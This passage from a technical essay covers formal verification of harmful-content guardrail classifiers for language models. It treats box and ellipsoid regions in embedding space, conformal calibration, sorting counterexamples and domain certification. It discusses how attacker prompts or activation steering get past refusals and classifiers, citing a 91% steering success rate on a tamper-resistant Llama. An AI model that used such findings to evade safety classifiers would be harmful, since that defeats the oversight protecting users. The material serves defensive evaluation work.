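The lowest-scoring of the 10,000 points is only about 3.85 standard deviations below the mean. With 768 axes, the corner is 28 times as far from the mean. Half of all points lie on the unfavourable side of the mean on any one axis, but only about 1 in 10²³¹ lies on that side on all 768. To pass, a classifier would need its average score for harmful texts to be more than 107 standard deviations above the threshold on the z scale.

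If a single axis has all the weight, the other axes don't affect the score, and the worst corner has the same score as the lowest-scoring example. This happened with the rotated box around prompts P, Q and R, which is why it passed so easily. Real heads fall between the two extremes. For a head with unequal weights wᵢ and standard deviations sᵢ, the distance is 3.85 × Σ|wᵢ|sᵢ / √(Σwᵢ²sᵢ²), still assuming independent Gaussian axes, so researchers can estimate it from numbers they already have.

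In the published results, BERT's z values appear to average about 0, with a standard deviation of at most 0.74. The lowest score on any construction record, 0.070, corresponds to a z of −2.6. If BERT's vectors have 768 coordinates and the weight is spread evenly across them, z at the worst corner could be as low as −79. Kezins and colleagues don't publish z at the worst corners, so nobody else can tell how far below the real records those corners are.

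The corners would be empty even without the Gaussian assumption. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, study a technique in which researchers copy part of one text's vector into another's to learn what that part does. They prove that such mixing eventually produces vectors unlike any natural one. In their simplest case, the natural vectors fill a disc of radius r around the origin. Taking the first coordinate from the point (r, 0) and the second from (0, r) gives (r, r), which lies outside the disc, 1.41r from the centre. The same happens with every shape except a box whose sides are parallel to the axes. A corner of a bounding box is this kind of mixture, since each of its coordinates comes from the example that set the limit in that dimension.

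Grant and colleagues add that an unnatural vector can be harmless if it differs from natural ones only in directions that don't affect the next layer. This doesn't apply to the worst corner, because on every axis with a non-zero weight, the verifier chooses the limit that lowers the score.

Researchers who verify image classifiers can see the problem in the counterexamples. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) describes a search for handwritten digits that a network classifies with low confidence. It reports that when the verifier could use any combination of pixels, the counterexamples were often random noise "and arguably of little value". In *VeriFlow* (2024), Abu Zaid, Neider and Yalçıner got similar noise images from a traditional verifier, but got meaningful ones after restricting the search to images that were typical according to a model of the data.

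In *Distribution Models for Falsification and Verification of DNNs*, Toledo, Shriver and colleagues tested the idea more widely, with seven tools and 93 models of the data. They trained a network to generate realistic images from a short list of numbers, then let the tools search only over those numbers. The counterexamples looked much more like real data. But the tools couldn't handle the intended ball-shaped set of numbers, so they searched the smallest cube containing it. In d dimensions, the cube's corners are √d times as far from the centre as the ball's surface, so the search again included some of the empty space.

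### From a vector back to a text

A counterexample to a guardrail specification is a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. People can dismiss an image of random noise at a glance, but they can't tell by looking at these numbers whether any text produces them.

For vectors that come from real texts, Kezins and colleagues go too far when they write that it is "fundamentally impossible" to turn such a vector back into a prompt because it compresses the whole text into a single point. In principle, the last vector of a real prompt identifies that prompt. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove that in models that read from left to right, such as GPT-2 and Llama but not BERT, two different prompts almost surely give different vectors at the last token. Exceptions have probability zero when training starts from random weights.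 They also ran billions of comparisons on six models and found no two prompts with the same vector.

Nikolaou and colleagues provide an algorithm for finding the prompt. It tries every token in the vocabulary at the first position, keeps the one whose vector matches, and moves on to the next position. It needs the vector at every position, but a guardrail counterexample consists of only the last one. They leave recovering the prompt from only the last vector to future work. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026), a more recent study of the same problem, also starts from the vectors at all positions.

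The more basic difficulty is the embedding gap, which means there may be no prompt to find. In *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) make this precise by noting that one can number all possible prompts 1, 2, 3 and so on, so their vectors form a countable set, which takes up no volume in the space. Mishra and colleagues call everything outside this set a hole.

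They study steering, in which a researcher adds a fixed vector to a model's internal vectors to change its behaviour, for example to stop it refusing harmful requests. They prove that, almost surely, no prompt produces the resulting vectors. They then ran the algorithm of Nikolaou and colleagues on three small language models. It recovered the original prompts from ordinary vectors but failed at the first token on steered ones. When they forced it to choose the closest token at each position, it mostly reproduced the original prompt, and the model responded to that prompt normally.

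A box corner isn't a steered vector, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover it. But the experiment suggests that decoding a counterexample by finding the text with the nearest vector might well produce an ordinary harmful prompt that the classifier flags.

A model can also fail when its internal vectors are changed, even if it doesn't fail in the same way on any of the texts tried. Mishra and colleagues tested a version of Llama 3 that its developers had trained to withstand tampering with its internal vectors. On 572 harmful requests, forcing the reply to begin with "Here" never worked, while steering the internal vectors worked 91% of the time. Other textual attacks might have succeeded.

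A counterexample still matters, because a prompt can get past the classifier without hitting the worst corner exactly. If the corner fails by a wide margin, the points around it fail too, and any harmful text whose vector lands in the failing part of the region is a real miss. Mishra and colleagues' theorem covers only exact matches, and they leave near matches for later work. The practical approach is to start with texts, run many of them through the network, and see which ones land in the failing part.

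### What the convex hull can tell

As shown earlier, the classifier flags an entire convex hull exactly when it flags every construction example, so SAT verdicts are easy to sort into two groups.

If a construction example in the box scores at or below the threshold, a reviewer can read its text. Otherwise, every failing point in the box lies outside the convex hull of the examples there, as in the counterexample for prompts A to D. The failing corner is at the box's lower limit on the first axis, which only D reaches, but it is well above D on the second axis, so no weighted average of the four prompts can produce it.

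A point outside the hull can still be realistic, because in hundreds of dimensions almost all new texts fall outside. The scores of the construction examples are more informative. Suppose the classifier flags all 10,000 of them, and a new harmful text comes from the same source. The classifier would miss the new text only if it scored lower than all 10,000, which has a probability of at most 1 in 10,001 by the earlier argument about ranks. This limit holds however low the score at the worst corner is, so a SAT verdict adds almost no evidence about texts from that source once the classifier has flagged every example. The verdict could still point to a weakness that an attacker might exploit with prompts of another kind.

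### Sorting counterexamples

Engineers in other fields check whether a counterexample is real by replaying it. *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) describes a loop for computer-controlled machines in which a tool proposes a dangerous scenario and a simulation of the machine shows whether the danger occurs. If it doesn't, the engineer excludes that scenario and searches again until the simulation confirms one or time runs out.

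*Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading* (2026) applies a similar check to models that predict where the ground will slide sideways in an earthquake. Every counterexample was an input that the model got wrong according to the specification. In one, the model predicted a 54% chance of sliding under conditions for which the Christchurch data contained no observed cases. Both counterexamples that the paper discusses in detail were near the specification's limits, where data was sparse.

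An earthquake model takes measurements such as groundwater depth, so an expert can judge whether a counterexample describes a plausible site. A guardrail counterexample has no such description, so most of the work is looking for texts.

1. Recompute the score. For a rotated box, convert the worst corner back to the original coordinates with x = Vx̃ and apply the original weights. A mismatch means there is a bug in the rotation or the limits.

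2. Score every construction example inside the region and read those at or below the threshold. The readers should not see the scores, and they need a written rule on whether to judge the prompt, the reply or the whole exchange. If a text is harmful, the classifier has missed it. If it is benign, its label is wrong, and the researcher should remove it, redraw the region and start again.

3. Score a large set of benign texts and read those that are inside the region and at or below the threshold. A text that really is benign shows that the region is too large. One that turns out to be harmful is a miss that a wrong label had hidden.

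4. Compare z at the worst corner with z for the lowest-scoring example in the region. If the corner is 50 standard deviations below the mean and the example only 4, the corner is almost certainly far from any natural text.

5. Search for texts in the failing part of the region. Good candidates are rewordings of the lowest-scoring harmful examples, prompts from red-teaming, and ordinary traffic. Read any text that lands there. If none of 10,000 randomly chosen texts does, the true rate in similar traffic is probably below 3 in 10,000, although one may still exist.

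The first step can be short because the check for a box and a weighted sum is exact. Verifiers for deeper networks often overestimate the set of possible outputs, so they can report violations that don't exist, as *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) explains. An oversized region causes a different kind of false alarm, in which the classifier does leave the point unflagged, but the specification shouldn't have required it to flag that point.

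Stopping at the first text found is a mistake. The failing part of a box usually contains infinitely many points, so a single SAT verdict can involve missed harmful texts, wrong labels, benign texts and empty corners at once. Excluding one point and searching again, as in the loop for machines, wouldn't help much, since the point with the next-lowest score is right beside the excluded one.

### Were the published verdicts artefacts?

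Kezins and colleagues argue that their SAT verdicts are "not mere artifacts of geometric over-approximation". They cite the lowest scores on the harmful construction records, which range from 0.002 to 0.070, all below every threshold.

For the single boxes, real records do fail as well as empty corners. But the scores of those records come from ordinary testing and are enough to decide the result without a verifier. GPT-2 would have passed only with a threshold below its lowest score, 0.002, and would then probably have flagged nearly everything.

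At the optimal thresholds, the result for two of the models was already predictable from the small test. BERT missed 14 of the 100 held-out harmful records and GPT-2 missed 15, so each would be expected to miss well over a thousand of the 10,000 construction records. Llama flagged all 100, so its lowest score of 0.003 adds information that the test did not provide.

The lowest of 10,000 scores is unusually sensitive to labeling errors, so it may not belong to a harmful text. Llama flagged all of the harmful test records and three of the 100 benign ones. At the error rate of one in 1,000 considered earlier, about ten of the construction records would be benign texts mislabeled as harmful. If they score like other benign texts, nearly all of them would fall below the threshold, and the record that scored 0.003 could easily be one of them.

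Kezins and colleagues print two missed exchanges. The one with the reply about news articles is a real miss only if the classifier is supposed to judge the whole exchange. The other is harmful either way, so it is good evidence of at least one real miss. However, they don't give the scores for these exchanges or say which classifiers missed each one.

The low scores don't show why the clustered boxes failed. A record labelled harmful that scores 0.003 is unusual for its class, so it could well be a noise point, and Kezins and colleagues draw no boxes around noise points. If all the low-scoring records were outside the boxes, the classifier could flag every example labelled harmful in a box, and the box could still return SAT because of a corner or a benign text inside it.

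On Llama, benign texts are a likely cause of the SAT result. By the earlier count, its boxes contain at least 13, and perhaps 33, benign records that the classifier correctly clears. These records would have produced SAT even if the classifier had never missed a harmful text. The same may be true of GPT-2 at its optimal threshold, though the margin there is only 8 to 10 records.

BERT's boxes contained almost no benign test records, so something else must explain its verdicts, and the explanation may depend on the threshold. At a threshold of 0.48, so many harmful records score too low that some of them are probably inside the boxes. At 0.13, few score too low, and all of them could be noise points. In that case, the failure could plausibly come from an empty corner of a box.

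Counting the low-scoring construction records in each box would show which boxes failed on a real example.

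## Repairing a region and deciding whether to verify

How to repair a region depends on its purpose. A developer who wants to assure others that a classifier catches harmful texts needs high region recall, because an UNSAT verdict cannot guarantee higher recall for the classifier than the region has. Someone looking for the classifier's failures needs high region precision, so that a counterexample probably points to harmful texts rather than benign ones that the classifier rightly cleared. A region with 20% recall and 99% precision would be useful for finding failures, but an UNSAT verdict on it could not guarantee classifier recall above 20%.

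Precision matters for assurance too, because a single unflagged benign text inside the region makes the proof impossible. A developer who wants assurance could therefore require that the lower end of the interval for region recall be at least, say, 80%, and that no unflagged benign test text fall inside the region. For a search, the developer might require a precision of 90% at the expected base rate and a worst point whose z is not far below that of the lowest-scoring example. Without the second search requirement, the verifier may return an empty corner of the region, however high the precision is.

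The team should write these numbers down before anyone measures the region, because people who have seen a recall of 62% easily persuade themselves that 60% was always enough.

### Choosing the recall first

Shrinking a box or splitting it into clusters changes its recall by an amount the researcher can learn only by testing. Conformal prediction, a statistical method for attaching guarantees to any model's output, lets the researcher choose the recall first and then find the region size that gives it.

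The researcher builds a region from the construction set and sets aside a separate calibration set of n harmful texts. The score of each calibration text is the size the region would need to include it. For a box with centre c and half-widths rᵢ, this is the factor by which the box would have to grow or shrink:

s(x) = the largest of |x̃ᵢ − cᵢ| / rᵢ over all axes

The researcher sorts the scores and scales the box by the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest score, where n is the number of calibration texts, α is the share of harmful texts that the region may miss, and the brackets mean rounding up. For a recall of 90% and 100 calibration texts, 101 × 0.9 is 90.9, so the researcher scales the box by the 91st smallest score.

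A new harmful text from the same source then falls inside the region with probability at least 1 − α, by the rank argument used earlier for the sides of a box. Here the probability is 91/101, or 90.1%.

*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) credits the theorem to Vovk, Gammerman and Saunders. It also describes a version for detecting outliers, with toxic online comments as one worked example. That version limits how often a new member of a known class falls outside the threshold. A harmful region needs this guarantee, with harmful texts as the known class.

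Unlike the earlier floor on expected recall, the rule also works for rotated boxes, because the calibration texts are not used to choose the axes.

For example, the five harmful prompts used earlier to test the rotated box around prompts P, Q and R can serve as a tiny calibration set. Their scores are 0.36, 0.64, 0.66, 1.21 and 3.24. For a recall of 60%, the rule uses the fourth-smallest score, so the box grows by a factor of 1.21. For 80%, it uses the fifth, 3.24. For 90%, it would need a sixth score, which doesn't exist, so it can't guarantee that recall with any finite box. A target of 90% requires at least nine calibration texts, one more than the eight per category that 100 texts would provide for Aegis2.0.

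The box still contains only one of the five benign prompts when enlarged 3.24 times. Its worst corner has a z of 1.6 and a score of 0.83, so the verdict is UNSAT at τ = 0.7. In general, the largest factor that still allows a proof is the gap between z at the centre and the threshold, divided by the deduction for the original box. Here it is (3.625 − 0.847)/0.625, or 4.4. Before running a verifier, a researcher can find out how much recall a proof could cover by counting the calibration texts with scores below this limit.

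The guarantee is an average over possible calibration sets. According to Angelopoulos and Bates, the recall of a single region follows a known distribution. They recommend about 1,000 calibration texts, which typically keeps recall between 88% and 92% when the target is 90%. With 100 texts, recall would usually be between 85% and 94%, and it would fall below 90% about 45% of the time. A researcher with 100 texts who wants 95% confidence that this region reaches 90% should set the threshold at the 96th smallest score instead of the 91st.

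Conformal sizing does not control precision, because the rule enlarges the region until it reaches the target, however many benign texts the region includes. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, call the choice of score the most important decision in using the method, since a poor score gives valid but uninformative sets.

### Uses in robotics and guardrails

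The closest precedent is *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (Feldman, Vincent and colleagues, 2025), in which a person watches a robot and stops it whenever it becomes unsafe. The method scores a new state by its distance from the nearest known unsafe state and finds the distance that captures a chosen share of future unsafe states. It reuses the original examples for calibration, which helps when there are only about 25 of them. For a guardrail, the same design would put a ball of radius r around every harmful example. The lowest z in the region would then be the lowest z among the examples minus r times the length of w, so the check would remain exact. In hundreds of dimensions, though, even nearest neighbours tend to be far apart, so the balls would be large.

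Work on language-model classifiers has mostly applied the rule to their scores. *ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) sets thresholds for phishing detectors using 2,000 legitimate emails and a false-alarm target of 1%. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the scorer, false alarms fell from 4.0% to 0.8% and recall fell from 93.8% to 87.5%. GPT-4o gave only ten distinct scores, so the nearest safe threshold was very strict and recall dropped from 88.7% to 56.4%. *C-SafeGen* (2026) builds a conformal certificate around an existing guardrail model that checks a reply claim by claim as another model writes it.

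Classifier scores can provide a probabilistic guarantee without a region or a verifier. If a developer sets τ just below the tenth-lowest score of 100 harmful calibration texts, the classifier will flag a new harmful text from the same source with a probability of about 90%. A region is worth the extra work only if someone wants certainty about every text whose vector falls inside it, including texts that an attacker chose.

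### When new texts differ from the calibration set

All these guarantees assume that a new harmful text and the calibration texts are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. This is true if all the texts are drawn independently from one source, but not if the new text is an attacker's prompt.

Bista and colleagues show that if the probability of any event differs by at most ε between the old source and the new one, the false-alarm rate can exceed its target by at most ε. By the same argument, the recall of a region can fall short of its target by at most ε. If a fifth of new harmful texts belong to a kind missing from the calibration set, a recall of 90% could drop to about 70%. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) shows that the loss depends on how much the scores change, not the raw data. New topics therefore cause no loss if their vectors need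 regions of the same size as before.

A team can also watch for new sources of attack. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (2026) uses conformal methods to detect them in a stream of prompts, but these methods have less power the closer a new source is to the nearest known one.

If the team knows which categories matter, it can calibrate a separate region for each, as Angelopoulos and Bates recommend for groups, and use all the regions together. This prevents high recall for toxicity from hiding zero recall for weapons.

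The team should freeze the network, the axes and the region's shape before it looks at the calibration texts. Bista and colleagues follow a similar order with their scorer, which they train, validate and freeze before calibrating on separate data. If the team retrains the network, it has to repeat the whole sequence with fresh texts.

### Ellipsoids

A box often fails at a corner that is far from every text. An ellipsoid, which is a stretched and tilted sphere, has no corners. If μ is the average of the construction vectors and Σ is their covariance matrix, the ellipsoid of radius R contains every x with

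(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ) ≤ R²

The square root of the left-hand side is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how unusual a vector is after allowing for the spread and correlation of its coordinates. *SALLIE* (2026), a paper on detecting jailbreaks from models' internal vectors, describes an earlier attack detector that uses this distance, built for models that read both images and text. For conformal sizing, each calibration text's score is its Mahalanobis distance, and R is the 91st smallest of the 100 scores.

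The check is exact. A change of coordinates turns the ellipsoid into a ball of radius R and the weight vector into one of length √(wᵀΣw). Within a ball, a weighted sum falls fastest in the direction opposite to the weights, so the lowest z is

z_min = w · μ + b − R√(wᵀΣw)

Kezins and colleagues already calculate w · μ + b and wᵀΣw for their mixture certificates, so testing an ellipsoid would take almost no extra computation. By the earlier estimate, BERT's mean z is about 0.13 standard deviations above the optimal threshold, so any ellipsoid of the fitted shape with R above about 0.13 would return SAT.

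The table shows how many standard deviations of z separate the mean from the lowest z in each region. The calculation assumes that harmful vectors follow a Gaussian distribution, and the ellipsoid covers 95% of them. The box figures are the earlier ones, for 10,000 examples and equal weight on independent axes.

| Dimensions | Ellipsoid | Box |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.3 | 12 |
| 100 | 11 | 39 |
| 768 | 29 | 107 |
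| 4,096 | 65 | 246 |

In 768 dimensions, the ellipsoid's worst point is much closer than the box's. The ellipsoid also has higher recall, since a box around 10,000 examples would contain only about 86% of new ones.

The box is sometimes a better choice than the ellipsoid. The ellipsoid's figure is the same however the weight is spread across the axes, but the box's figure falls to 3.85 if one axis has all the weight. With 768 dimensions, the box is better if fewer than about 56 axes share the weight equally.

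A gap of 29 standard deviations is still far more than a real classifier is likely to have. Most points of a Gaussian cloud in 768 dimensions have a Mahalanobis distance near √768, or about 28, so R has to be at least that large to include them. A typical point is that far away because it deviates slightly on hundreds of axes. But the ellipsoid also contains the point at the same distance whose entire deviation is in the direction that lowers the score, and text is unlikely to be there.

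### Fewer dimensions, with limits on the rest

The required gap shrinks quickly as the number of dimensions falls, but the region must still limit every direction that has weight in the head, because the head adds up all 768 terms. If the region limited only, say, the 20 directions in which harmful vectors vary most, and any of the other 748 had weight, the verifier would always return SAT, as with the decision tree's boxes. Fixing those 748 directions at their average values would exclude almost every new text.

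The dropped part also needs a limit, such as a maximum distance ρ from its average. It can then lower z by at most ρ times the length of the dropped weights, and we subtract both this amount and the ellipsoid's. Suppose the 20 kept directions give z a standard deviation of 1, and the other 748 together add only 0.1, spread evenly across them. If each part covers 97.5% of harmful vectors, the two together cover at least 95%. Under the same Gaussian assumption, the kept part can lower z by up to 5.8 and the dropped part by up to 2.9, for a total of 8.7 instead of 29. If the dropped directions had as much influence on z as the kept ones, they alone could lower it by nearly 29, and splitting them off would not help.

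Limiting only the dropped directions' contribution to z, which is a single number, makes proofs easy but partly defines "harmful" as "high-scoring". In the extreme case, with no kept directions, the proof would show only that the classifier flags texts with high scores.

Changing the classifier is cleaner. A developer can compress the representation to 20 numbers, train a new head on those and deploy the result. The dropped directions then don't affect the score, so they need no limits. The new classifier may be less accurate, so the developer has to measure its accuracy.

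### From a first measurement to a decision

In this invented case, a team wants assurance for a classifier that represents each text as 768 numbers and has a threshold of 0.7. The team adopts the two requirements suggested above and allows three rounds, each with 1,000 new harmful and 1,000 new benign test texts. The last column gives the smallest number of benign texts that must be inside the region and unflagged.

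| Round | Region | Harmful inside | 95% interval for recall | Benign inside | Benign flagged | Inside and unflagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One rotated box | 230 | 20% to 26% | 30 | 10 | at least 20 |
| 2 | Ellipsoid sized for 90% | 902 | 88% to 92% | 48 | 10 | at least 38 |
| 3 | Ellipsoid in 20 dimensions | 896 | 88% to 91% | 6 | 9 | 0 (checked) |

The box in round 1 fails both requirements. Most of the harmful texts it misses fall outside it on only a few axes and belong to familiar categories, so the box's shape is a more likely cause than a missing kind of harm. The team replaces the box with an ellipsoid and sets R to the 901st smallest of 1,000 calibration scores.

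That repairs recall but brings more benign texts into the region. The verifier would certainly return SAT, so running it would waste time. The team reads the 48 benign texts and finds that only five are mislabeled. The other 43 are benign, and the classifier flags too few of them for a proof to be possible. Shrinking the ellipsoid would reduce recall, so the team rebuilds the representation. It compresses the vectors to 20 numbers each, retrains the network to separate the two classes and repeats the calibration.

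In round 3, the classifier flags all six benign texts inside the region, so both requirements hold and the team runs the check. The mean z of the harmful construction texts is 4.5, the standard deviation is 0.6 and R is 5.5. The lowest z is 4.5 − 5.5 × 0.6 = 1.2, which gives a score of 0.77, and the verdict is UNSAT. The team can state that the classifier flags every text whose vector is inside the ellipsoid, and that the ellipsoid contains roughly 88% to 91% of harmful texts from the same source.

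The proof requires a much better classifier than an ordinary test would. If the scores followed a bell curve, a mean 1.3 standard deviations above the threshold would be enough to flag 90% of harmful texts, but the proof requires a mean 5.5 standard deviations above it.

With a mean z of 3.5, the lowest z would have been 0.2 and the verdict would have been SAT. The team would then have sorted the counterexamples as described earlier. It would have repaired the classifier and kept the region if it found a real harmful text that the classifier missed, or rebuilt the region if it found a benign text. If it found neither, it would have had no finding either way. After the third round, the team should stop and publish ordinary test results, because further attempts would mostly be a search for a region that happens to pass.

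### What to report

A reader can judge a verdict only if the report on it contains the following:

- the purpose of the region, the minimum values and the date the team set them, and the number of regions it tried
- the number of construction examples n, the length of the vectors d, and the data used to choose any rotated axes
- the sizes of the construction, tuning, calibration and test sets, and whether texts from the same source stayed together
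- the four counts of harmful and benign texts inside and outside the region, with intervals for recall and for the share of benign texts inside
- the share of harmful texts in the test and the base rate expected in use
- the recall and the number of test texts for each category of harm, and how many labels a person checked
- the verdict for each region and threshold, including each separate box, with the lowest z in the region and the lowest z of any example inside it
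- the results of sorting the counterexamples, with the number of real misses, wrong labels and benign texts, and the number of texts searched

### If no region passes

For some harms, there may be no suitable region. *TERM* (2026), a paper on defending against jailbreaks, plots vectors from a middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The attack prompts are scattered over several areas and overlap with benign prompts, and no single region captures all of them. The paper treats these flattened plots as qualitative evidence only, and the vectors come from a chatbot not trained as a classifier.

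A developer whose chatbot has a narrow job can instead try to guarantee that it stays within a permitted domain. Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs*, call this domain certification. Their method, VALID, adds a small "guide" model that has learned only from text in the domain. The chatbot L proposes a reply y to a prompt x. The system sends the reply only if L(y|x), the probability that the chatbot gives it, is at most 2^(kN) times the guide's probability G(y), where N is the number of tokens and k sets the strictness. After T rejected proposals, the system declines to answer. For every possible prompt, the probability of sending y is therefore at most

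2^(kN) × T × G(y)

The bound doesn't depend on the prompt, so an attacker can't raise it by rewording the prompt. Suppose k is 4, T is 1, and a forbidden reply has 20 tokens, each of which has an average probability of 2⁻¹⁰ under the guide. The bound is then 2⁸⁰ × 2⁻²⁰⁰ = 2⁻¹²⁰, or about 10⁻³⁶. A reply on a permitted topic has a much higher probability under the guide, so the bound can exceed 1 and restrict nothing.

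VALID reduces the specification problem but does not remove it. Instead of a region of harmful vectors, it needs a guide that gives forbidden replies low probabilities. The bound also applies to only one exact reply at a time, so a billion forbidden replies with a bound of 10⁻⁹ each could have a total probability of 1. Emde and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can list every forbidden reply, so in practice they certify a finite sample.

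Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Improving LLM Domain Certification with Pretrained Guide Models*, present PRISM, which trains a pretrained guide on examples from inside and outside the domain. They test it on a medical chatbot based on Llama-3-8B, which answers 72.5% of a set of medical questions correctly without restriction. When each out-of-domain reply must have a bound of 10⁻¹⁰, accuracy falls to 0.4% with VALID, because the system rejects nearly every good answer, but only to 72.4% with the best version of PRISM.

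PRISM classifies a reply without using the prompt. Zhang and colleagues give the example of "Once a year", which is a sensible answer when someone asks how often to file a tax return but a bad one when they ask how often to shower. A reply can also be on topic and still be unsafe. When they tested PRISM on false but plausible medical explanations, the best version's F1 was 80%, compared with more than 99% on ordinary conversations from outside the domain.
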